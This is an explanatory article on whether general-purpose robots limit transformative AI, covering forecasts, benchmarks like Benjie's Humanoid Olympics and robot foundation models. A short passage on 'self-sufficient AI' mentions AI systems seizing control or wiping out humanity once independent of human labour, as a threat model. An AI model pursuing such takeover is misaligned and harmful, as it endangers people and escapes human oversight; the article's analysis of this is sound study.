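# Are human-like robots a bottleneck for transformative AI?

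## What would it mean for robots to hold back transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters expect it within a few years. Others reply that the economy depends on physical work such as digging, wiring and repair, and that machines able to do this work as flexibly as people are a long way off. They expect AI confined to computers to change the world less, and later, than its successes on computers suggest. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (2026) calls the dynamics of robotics "a key crux in timeline disagreements". How much robots matter depends on which transformation a forecaster has in mind, and on whether anything else can do the physical work until capable robots exist.

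### The main terms

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave "transformative AI" its usual definition: AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. As LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out, the definition specifies the AI's effects but not its abilities. An AI that never moved an object could qualify if it changed the economy or the balance of power between states enough. Holden Karnofsky's fuller version, from the same year, includes AI that could, unaided, perform all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing some other important technology. Many scientists work with their hands, so AI might need robots to meet this criterion.

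Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about whether moving a body is one of them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at a well-educated adult and deliberately leave out motor skill and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators (the parts that produce movement). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) include control of a body or robotic actuators in their list of abilities, though they do not cover touch in detail. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, 2026), and much valuable work is manual. Whether AGI needs robots can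 therefore depend entirely on the definition chosen.

The technological singularity is a looser idea. In the version the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised in 2005, machine intelligence overtakes humanity and technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the word for something gradual. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started, while noting that robots were not yet walking the streets. A year later he said on a podcast that the singularity was under way, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). In the same article, the industry analyst Brian Jackson objected that a singularity would also involve AI choosing its own goals and being able to sustain itself. Machines that sustain themselves need some way to repair their own hardware, but Altman's gradual singularity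 can begin without it.

Serious forecasts depend more on two feedback loops. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research again. In an industrial explosion, robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Altman describes how the industrial loop might start: people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, argues that the industrial loop will start later than the intelligence loop and run more slowly at first. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, and data on how people do them is scarce and expensive to gather. Robots also take time to manufacture. A company that had perfected a humanoid robot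 would need years to produce millions, whereas a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once.

Self-sufficient AI is Cotra's term for AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to survive and grow with no human labour. The test is whether, if every person suddenly died, the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and replace whatever wore out. An AI that could in principle operate repair robots might still fail the test if people had been doing the repairs at power stations and the robots were not already in place.

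Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) counts any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts as a robot, including a robot vacuum cleaner. The disputes about transformative AI concern a much more capable machine, the general-purpose robot, which can do most manual tasks a person can, in places and with objects it has not encountered before. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives a sense of what this requires. Such a robot would have to work out how to get a screwdriver into a cramped piece of machinery, or clear a path to the spice bottle at the back of a shelf, and then plan again if a bolt stuck or a child ran into the kitchen.

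### How a missing input sets the pace

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage sets the pace however plentiful the other inputs are. Suppose that a house takes 100 hours of planning and 1,000 hours of manual work, and that neither can stand in for the other. A builder with P hours of planning and M hours of manual work can then finish

min(P/100, M/1,000)

houses. With 1,000 hours of planning and 10,000 hours of manual work, that makes ten. If AI supplies unlimited planning, the builder still finishes ten, because the crews have no hours left. Twice the crews would mean twenty.

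Real production is rarely so rigid. Better plans can save labour on site, and if they cut the manual work per house to 500 hours, the original crews can build twenty houses. Some of the planners whom AI has replaced may also take manual jobs. Manual labour still limits how many houses can be built, but that limit has risen without any robots.

Speed follows a similar rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes on steps AI cannot accelerate, and let AI make everything else k times faster. The whole project then runs

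1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast, and however large k becomes, the figure stays below 1/s. A project with 1% physical work could approach a hundredfold acceleration without robots. One with 50% could not quite double its speed. It is therefore not enough to show that some process contains manual steps, since nearly every process does. The size of the manual share matters, and so does the chance of shrinking it.

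People who call robots a bottleneck may also have different schedules in mind. In a hypothetical case, highly capable AI is three years away if nothing delays it, and capable robots take eight years to develop.

- Robots might be a step that must come first. If AI could not become generally intelligent until it had a robot body to learn with, the two periods would add up, and the wait would be eleven years.
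- Robots might be a step that can run in parallel. Engineers work on robots while other researchers work on AI, and an outcome that needs both arrives when the slower one does, after eight years. AI that sped up robotics on its arrival would shorten the wait further.
- Robots might be an input that has a substitute. If people can do the manual work under AI direction, the outcome can begin after three years, plus whatever time it takes to organise the people.

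Much of the disagreement over dates is about these schedules. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about timing as well as how hard robots are to build. Cotra expects physical work and software to be automated in parallel, while Lee expects a long wait that begins only once somebody has a working prototype with the abilities of a human body. Yet Lee accepts in principle that people wearing cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost.

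Human labor is also a cheap substitute for robots at present. Anthropic estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. Employers who can find willing workers therefore have little reason to buy robots or wait for them.

### Four stages a forecast may be about

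Forecasts of "powerful AI" can refer to any of four stages, and the case for needing robots is different at each.

Automated AI research is the stage that least obviously needs robots. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that AI systems are increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies, and that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming. The research consists largely of reading, reasoning, writing code and running experiments on chips. People still have to build the data centres and make the chips, so a shortage of workers could slow the research even though the research itself needs no manual labour.

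The next case is AI that outperforms human experts at cognitive work in general. Its need for robots would vary by field, since mathematicians can work without a laboratory but materials scientists usually can't. Forethought notes that some kinds of technological progress may not accelerate until an industrial explosion is under way, because they depend on physical infrastructure for experiments. An AI could therefore be better than every chemist at choosing the next experiment but still need someone to run it.

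Transforming the physical economy means producing far more food, housing, energy and machinery, and people or machines have to move the material. But there is already a vast supply of human labour, and AI could make it more productive by monitoring work, advising each worker and reorganising whole factories. Whether robots are a bottleneck at this stage depends on how large a gain counts as a transformation, and how much of that gain people can deliver before they reach the limits of the human body.

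The last stage is AI that needs no human labour, so by definition people can no longer stand in for robots. Cotra uses farming to show that machines can account for almost all of the gain in output without being able to produce anything on their own. Without modern machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100% because the tractors would stand idle. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which a sector would still produce something without any people. AI research could pass that point while the production of AI (the mines, power stations, and chip and equipment factories) remained well short of it. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep existing AI systems running.

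This final stage matters to arguments about catastrophe because AI systems that wiped out humanity before reaching it would cut off their own power and repairs. However, Cotra adds that AI could seize control while still relying on people for physical tasks, and that very advanced AI might become independent through tiny self-replicating machines, without conventional robots.

Someone can therefore consistently believe that a lack of robots limits AI research only a little, limits economic growth somewhat, and completely prevents AI from becoming independent of people. An argument for one of these claims does not necessarily support the other two.

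### The main positions

The most far-reaching view is that general intelligence itself needs a body. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) propose this as a hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, though they add that a body may not be sufficient. They observe that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is good evidence that bodies can help produce intelligence, but much weaker evidence that intelligence requires them. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues instead that an intelligent system's symbols must be connected to what they stand for, and that a body is one of several ways to provide that connection. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving, but finds that the claim about all possible intelligence goes beyond the evidence. Even if the hypothesis is right, AI may not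 have to wait for physical robots, because Fellous and colleagues count simulated bodies in simulated worlds as embodied.

Davidson and Hadshar argue in the Forethought note that only the physical transformation needs robots. In their account, an intelligence explosion comes first, then people working under AI direction raise output for a while, and robots take over as that gain runs out.

Cotra expects advanced AI to deliver capable robots soon after it arrives. According to Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems that emerge from automated research would learn new skills, including operating robots and running a chip factory, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mainly be manufacturing enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. Newman, who is more doubtful, says a similar belief is widespread among AI people in San Francisco.

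Lee thinks hardware and production will impose a delay of ten to twenty years between the first adequate prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Six years earlier, Lee wrote about delivery robots that seemed to work well, but they are still not everywhere. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from a similar point, that production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight. However, they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build robots. Cotra expects the pace to change because the expansion will differ in both respects.

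These views are more compatible than the arguments between their holders suggest. Lee, Davidson and Hadshar could all be right if AI research advanced quickly and robots followed slowly. Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply, over how much very capable AI would shorten the work of designing, building and maintaining machines.

### Why the robot need not look like a person

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body shape. It may or may not be general-purpose, and some humanoids might only be able to dance. When people say that transformation depends on "human-like" robots, the relevant similarity is breadth of ability. *Physical AI* (2026) sets a similar standard for "physical AGI", which must work across different tasks, places and kinds of body, and learn skills it lacks without being redesigned for each task. A wheeled cart with two arms would come close to that standard if it could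 cook, rewire a socket and replace a pump in buildings it had never entered.

A robot's body shape involves trade-offs. Newman points out that a wheeled robot can carry more weight and is less likely to fall over, but generally cannot climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard. Forethought expects many of the early machines in an industrial explosion to be humanoid because factories and tools suit human bodies, with other shapes taking over once designers no longer have to accommodate people. One robot does not have to do everything, since a fleet of specialised robots could together cover the necessary range of tasks.

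Lee doubts that such fleets will be enough. Lee expects the cheapest arrangement in most workplaces to be a specialised robot that does 95% to 99% of a job and a person who does the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine, unloading the self-driving truck and fixing what breaks. These leftover tasks are scattered, and many are in places like crawl spaces, telephone poles or a mine in Chile. Lee therefore watches the number of humanoids for an early sign that machines are taking over these tasks. Cotra would watch how many people the whole system still needs, regardless of the shape of the machines that reduce that number.

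## How does doing one task well differ from being generally able?

Most public evidence about robots shows them doing a single task. A company releases a video of a robot folding a shirt or running a race, and viewers have to guess what else it can do. That guess affects any forecast that depends on general-purpose robots.

### Performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, lists confusing performance with competence as one of the seven errors. Performance is success at a particular task, and competence is the broader ability that such success would indicate in a person. In his example, a stranger in a foreign city who gives confident, sensible directions can reasonably be assumed to know how to pay on the bus and be able to explain it. Likewise,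 someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park surely knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, and that a three-month-old can't play. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer questions about such things.

When a person does one task well, we can infer that they can do similar tasks, because people learn related abilities together. Someone who can spread peanut butter has spent years holding things, and that practice also helps them handle jars, brushes and screwdrivers. Engineers can train a machine only to spread peanut butter, so we can't infer from its success that it can handle the other objects.

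Humanoid races show that a robot can excel at one task without being generally able. In April 2026 a robot called Lightning ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. According to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, and all of them followed a rehearsed course with support crews behind. Lightning hit a barricade, fell over and stayed down until its handlers stood it up. A person that fast could also run through a crowd in an unfamiliar town, but Brooks saw nothing in the race to suggest the robots could.

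That August, two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record, and most of the robots in the race crashed into the padded wall at the end. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* also describes a robot at the same event that played tennis against a person. The tennis is better evidence of competence because nobody could rehearse the opponent's shots.

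### Moravec's paradox

People are especially likely to misjudge robots because some of the most impressive tasks are among the easier ones to automate. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that natural selection has been refining animals' senses and muscles for up to a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore see and move so well that they don't notice how hard it is, while they find reasoning difficult because they are still bad at it.

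Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, finds this explanation incomplete because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that evolution heavily refines a skill only if it is both old and highly valuable for survival or reproduction, as seeing and moving are. These skills seem easy because nearly everyone has them to about the same degree, and people judge difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the average. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and much of software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, observes that language models were solving gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not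 write the answers down with a pencil.

The paradox is not an established law, however. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean taking a fair sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for machines, and checking whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes the pattern appear among the remaining tasks even if it doesn't hold for tasks in general.

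A second critic, in *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, suspects that the tasks people call easy or hard all fall within a narrow range of each ability. On an imaginary scale from 0 to 10, people might find object recognition easy at level 8 and difficult at 9, but symbol manipulation easy at 0.5 and very difficult at 1.5. A computer at level 2 on both scales would then seem brilliant at algebra but unable to recognize objects. This would explain Moravec's observation without a general rule that what people find hard is easy for machines.

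The history of computer vision is the most relevant objection for robotics. Moravec's argument applied to seeing as much as to moving, and for decades it appeared right about both. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas before Moravec's book appeared, and warns that using the paradox to rule out a similar jump in robotics is false comfort. Moravec was thinking about how hard it would be to reverse-engineer a human skill. Engineers now mostly let machines learn from examples instead (AI Snake Oil, *Exercises and discussion prompts*, 2024).

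Physical Intelligence accordingly attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. The web is full of text and labelled pictures, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because people don't consciously know how they do it. On this account, physical skills will stay hard for robots as long as the data is scarce, and how long ago a skill evolved doesn't help predict when that will change.

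### The robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, published fifteen everyday tasks as *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Holson chose them to be hard for the standard training method, learning from demonstration, in which a person steers a robot through a short activity hundreds of times and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. This works for folding towels, which needs only a rough pinch. Holson expected it to work poorly where a robot had to feel forces, move its fingers separately or place things with better than one-to-three-centimetre accuracy.

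| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Shown by Physical Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door | Gold |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out | Bronze, silver |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key | All three |
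| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand | Silver; gold only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan | All three |

Brooks cited the list that month in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay that predicts that robots trained without a sense of touch will fail. Brooks wrote that any eight-year-old could do all fifteen tasks, and that it would be easy to think of fifteen or thirty more that had little in common with them. Holson thought the hardest might take a year to a year and a half. By late December, Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing eleven of the fifteen, if the orange task counts.

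Physical Intelligence started from a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on many robot tasks that engineers can adapt to new ones. It then trained the model on each Olympic task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and the sock task needed about eight. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the average task. The company said it had not done everything it could to raise these figures. Its robots had no force sensors and only simple pincer grippers. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such equipment could do (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*).

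The robot did easier versions of some of the tasks Holson had set. It peeled the orange with a metal tool, so Physical Intelligence did not count that as a success. It also picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into its hand. The dress shirt task was physically impossible for the robot because its gripper would not fit inside the sleeve. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) relayed a report that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era could peel the orange without tools.

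Holson has since set fifteen harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, including cooking and plating a fried egg, hammering in a nail and putting a cover on a duvet. Brooks was right that more tasks would be easy to find. But Holson had picked the first fifteen because the methods of the time seemed unable to do them, and robots had done most of them after about three months.

### How errors compound

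A robot that completes half its tasks is a long way from being half as useful as a person. Most jobs consist of many steps, and one bad step can spoil the rest. If a robot completes each step with probability p, if the steps are independent, and if it cannot correct a failure, then it completes all n steps with probability

pⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time. Raising its reliability per step to 99% raises that to 82%, and 99.9% raises it to 98%. In a film of one step, a 95% robot and a 99% robot would look almost identical. The same arithmetic applies to whole tasks, so a robot with a 52% chance of finishing each of ten chores would finish all ten about once in 700 attempts.

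Real steps are not independent. If failures share a cause, such as poor lighting, they cluster in the same runs, and more runs succeed than the formula predicts. However, when robots learn by imitation, small errors can accumulate and make later steps less reliable. A slightly crooked grasp leaves the object at an angle the robot never encountered in training, so its next movement is less accurate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that ordinary demonstrations give little help with this problem because skilled demonstrators seldom get into the situations from which a robot needs to recover.

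People also drop things and miss keyholes, but they notice and try again. Suppose a robot recovers from a fraction r of its failed steps. Its reliability per step rises to

p + (1 − p)r

A robot can get better at long tasks by recovering from its failures, without becoming more skilful at any single movement. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. Recovering from half its failures raises its success rate to 97.5% per step and 60% over the whole task. If it could retry every failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, it would complete the task 95% of the time.

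To benefit from this, a robot has to notice the failure, still be able to undo it (which is impossible with a broken egg), and do something different the next time. Current systems often fail to do this. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how robot models handle failure, one robot missed the bowl it was meant to pick up and carried its empty gripper to the plate anyway. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) examined 231 failures in simulation. In 79% of them, the robot stopped before its time ran out because it had used up its planning turns, given up, or wrongly concluded that it had succeeded.

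In *FAR* (2026), Hao, Syed and colleagues found that a robot that simply retries a task often repeats its original mistake. They used each failure to steer the robot away from what it had just tried and added small variations to its movements, which raised success by an average of 11.7% in real-world tests. Physical Intelligence has human operators take over when a robot goes wrong, so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. The company's *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) reports that, after training with such corrections and trial and error, one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These long runs are much stronger evidence of reliability than a video of a robot making one cup of coffee.

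### How to judge a demonstration

Seven questions help to establish how much competence lies behind a demonstration.

1. Was the robot autonomous? If a person was steering it, the film shows what the hardware can do but not what the software can.
2. Is the film uncut and at normal speed? Holson required both in the first Olympics but dropped the speed rule in the second, joking that no robot company could manage it.
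3. How many trials were there, and how many failed? A robot that succeeds 52% of the time will produce at least one good take in five attempts 97% of the time. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.
4. Were the objects new to the robot? Folding the same shirt that appeared in training is much easier than folding any shirt.
5. Was the place new? The height of a table or the light from a window can change what the robot sees and how it has to move.
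6. Was the task new, or had engineers collected data for it? This separates a robot that can learn many tasks from one that can already do them.
7. How often did people help? They may have reset objects, freed a stuck gripper or taken over remotely. One customer that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models praised the newest one for reducing the fatigue of its "remote intervention team".

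Physical Intelligence's Olympic result does well on the first two questions. Trained models controlled the robots, and Holson, whose rules required autonomy and uncut film at normal speed, accepted nearly all the tasks as complete. The company also published its average success rate, 52%, but not the number of trials. It reported no separate tests with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar rooms, and did not state how often staff had to step in. Every task had its own training data, so the result shows how quickly the model learns a new task, but not whether it could do one without such training.

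Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. But the result came so quickly that Holson lowered the estimated wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Most of the remaining time is needed to make the robots reliable and safe. Holson compares this to the self-driving car company Waymo, which was testing on roads in 2009 but did not sell Holson a ride until 2024.

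### Can generality build up from many tasks?

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks argued that making chess programs better than any human had brought them no closer to competence at chess. Language models are the best reason to doubt that improving performance always fails to produce competence. They learned to predict an enormous variety of text, and became able to do many things nobody had specifically trained them to do. Models that also accept images can now answer all of Brooks's questions about the Frisbee. Brooks acknowledges that their proficiency was beyond what anyone had expected.

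Physical Intelligence expects robots to follow the same path. It aims to teach a model a wide enough range of behaviour that each new task needs only a little extra data, since nobody could teach it every task separately. The Olympics provided some support for this approach. When the company took an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots, and trained it on the tasks, the model succeeded at none of them and got only 9% of the way on average. A reader of Holson's newsletter objected that, with enough good demonstrations, a model can overfit to almost any task, which means learning the particular examples without the general skill. But if overfitting were the whole explanation, the ordinary model should have managed at least some of the tasks, so something learned from earlier robot tasks must have carried over.

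Competence is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is by how much new data each task requires. It is less clear how generally able robots can become. Language models could learn from the web, but Physical Intelligence agrees that robots have no easy way to avoid collecting physical data. Robots' mistakes are also harder to undo, since someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again but can't reverse the damage when a robot drops a plate.

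By Holson's rule of thumb, each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. At nine hours a task, 1,000 tasks would need 9,000 hours of demonstrations. If unfamiliar objects multiplied that by ten, and unfamiliar rooms by ten again, the total would be 900,000 hours, or about 450 years of full-time work by one operator. A large company could pay for that. But unless the first thousand tasks reduced the data needed for later ones, the next task would need another 900 hours.

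## What can general-purpose robots do in late 2026?

No robot in late 2026 can do most of the manual work that a person can. Paying customers use robots to pick warehouse goods, fold towels and deliver meals, but each machine does one kind of work in surroundings that suit it. More versatile robots, most of which run on foundation models, can tidy rooms they have never entered, though they fail too often to work unattended.

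### From camera images to movement

Physical Intelligence has published the design of one such model, π0.5. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used it to control wheeled robots with two arms, pincer grippers and an adjustable torso. Suppose someone tells one of these robots to put the dishes in the sink. The robot works through a cycle:

1. It takes pictures with four cameras, one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist, and reads the positions of its joints.
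2. From the pictures and the instruction, the model writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. From the subtask, the joint positions and the forward and wrist pictures, the model generates an action chunk. This is a short sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, with target speeds for the wheels.
4. Simple motor controllers move the robot towards these targets, which change 50 times a second. The robot then takes new pictures and generates another chunk. It updates the subtask less often.

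Each set of targets contains 18 or 19 numbers, so one second of movement takes at least 900 numbers. No separate program plans a path for the arms or checks for collisions.

Written as probabilities, the model splits its job in two:

p(s, a | o, ℓ) = p(s | o, ℓ) × p(a | o, s)

Here o stands for the pictures and joint positions, ℓ for the person's instruction, s for the subtask and a for the action chunk. The movements depend on the subtask but not directly on the original instruction. If the model chooses the wrong subtask, the arms can carry it out perfectly and achieve nothing useful. Separating the choice of subtask from the movements lets the model learn each from different material. Captioned pictures from the web help it recognise what belongs in a sink, and recordings of other robots help it learn to grip a plate.

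The model writes subtasks much as a language model writes text. It generates movements by flow matching, a method that gradually turns random numbers into useful ones. During training, the computer blends a recorded movement a with random noise ω:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

When τ is 0, x is pure noise, and when τ is 1, it is the recorded movement. The model receives x and learns to predict ω − a, the gap between the noise and the movement. Suppose the recording moves a gripper by 4 centimetres and the random value is −2. Halfway between them, x is 1. The gap is −6, and subtracting half of it from 1 gives 4, the recorded movement. In use, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. This method helps because there are often several good ways to grasp a plate, and a model that averaged a grasp from the left and one from the right might miss it.

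Physical Intelligence built π0.5 from a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then trained it further in two stages. The first stage included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the training examples. The rest came from arms fixed to tables, robots doing other tasks in laboratories, and more material from the web. The second stage concentrated on housework and added the flow-matching part. It also used sessions in which a person had told a robot, step by step, which subtask to do next.

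Black and colleagues then tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and loose items in drawers, mostly in two to five minutes. They got partial credit for unfinished tasks, so moving half the dishes earned about half marks. In a separate test in mock homes, a model trained in 104 places did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. For simple chores, training in many different places could apparently replace training in the home where the robot will work.

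Engineers usually teach such a model a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on recordings of that task. Since October 2026, outside companies have been able to do this through an online service from Physical Intelligence. The customer uploads recordings, Physical Intelligence fine-tunes the model on its own computers, and the fine-tuned model sends movement commands to the customer's robot over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

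A newer model, π0.7, needs less fine-tuning. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) gave it more detailed prompts. A second model draws a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and π0.7 moves the robot to match it. The researchers also labelled training recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. This lets the model learn from clumsy or failed attempts without copying them, because the prompt can later specify a fast, high-quality performance with no mistakes.

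With no extra training for the task, π0.7 operated an espresso machine about as well as models specialised for it. It also folded a T-shirt with a type of robot that had never done laundry in training, matching expert operators on their first attempts to do the same by remote control. This is good evidence of transfer between robots, but a first attempt by remote control is a much lower standard than a person folding a shirt by hand. To load a sweet potato into an unfamiliar air fryer, the robot needed a person to talk it through each step. The researchers could then use this coaching to train the part of the model that writes subtasks, so that the robot could do the job alone.

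### Fourteen tasks compared

The broadest recent survey of what robots can do is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which assessed 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. It considered only autonomous robots, which excludes the large majority of industrial robots because those follow scripts or a remote operator. For each task, Rivière and Denain took the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and gave the task one of five ratings based on that robot's reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places.

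| Rating | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
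| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in real places, but in a limited area or role | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proven economic value | Picking varied warehouse items; surveying underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the eleven handling tasks had. Even these results may overstate what robots can do. Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because there were enough demonstrations to judge, so jobs that no company had yet tried to automate were unlikely to be included. They also had to rely heavily on companies' own videos and figures.

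Warehouse picking was the one handling task in production. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It alerts a person in the rare cases it can't manage. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. The work is simple, and the company can design the warehouse around the robot and keep people out of its way.

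Towels are nearly as favourable because they are flat and similar. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate. In a commercial laundry service, DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

Household laundry is more varied, so success rates are lower. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. However, its π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. DYNA's robots had also worked in new places and with new garments, but apparently not with new types of clothing.

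Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. In the best example, a robot from Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a person drove in all the screws. The final plank had special handles for the robot to hold. Cooking robots had made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, and chefs used a pair of robotic arms called Zippy to cook meat. But people peeled and cut Zippy's ingredients beforehand, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. No robot had learned a new recipe from a handful of demonstrations, which the task required.

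Some of the most delicate skills were also the narrowest. Skild AI's robot turned wireless earphones the right way round and put them into their charging case. Google DeepMind's robot took about four times as long as a person to lace a shoe. It succeeded 70% of the time in an easy version of the task, after training on 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time in a messier version, after 3,000. Neither company showed the skill working on other objects. A factory that needed only one of these movements would do better with a purpose-built machine, so the skills have little practical value until robots can apply them more widely.

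Easy access to the objects can also make a task look closer to completion than it is. In one experiment, a robot plugged in four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each, but no robot had attempted the survey's task of fitting flexible cables inside a cramped computer case. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, lifted a trash bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, but it did not take the bag out of its indoor bin, tie it or walk anywhere with it.

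### Why navigation is ahead

Robots that mainly need to move around already work in some very difficult environments. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of autonomous trucks in remote mines. A small submarine called Hydrus inspects structures at depths of up to 300 metres. A NASA helicopter completed 72 flights on Mars, and it had to fly itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

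Rivière and Denain attribute this lead to differences between moving around and handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room and still arrive, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. A robot that is moving around mostly tries not to touch things, while one picking up a glass has to grip it firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Engineers can also expect navigation skills trained in simulation to carry over to the real world more reliably than handling skills.

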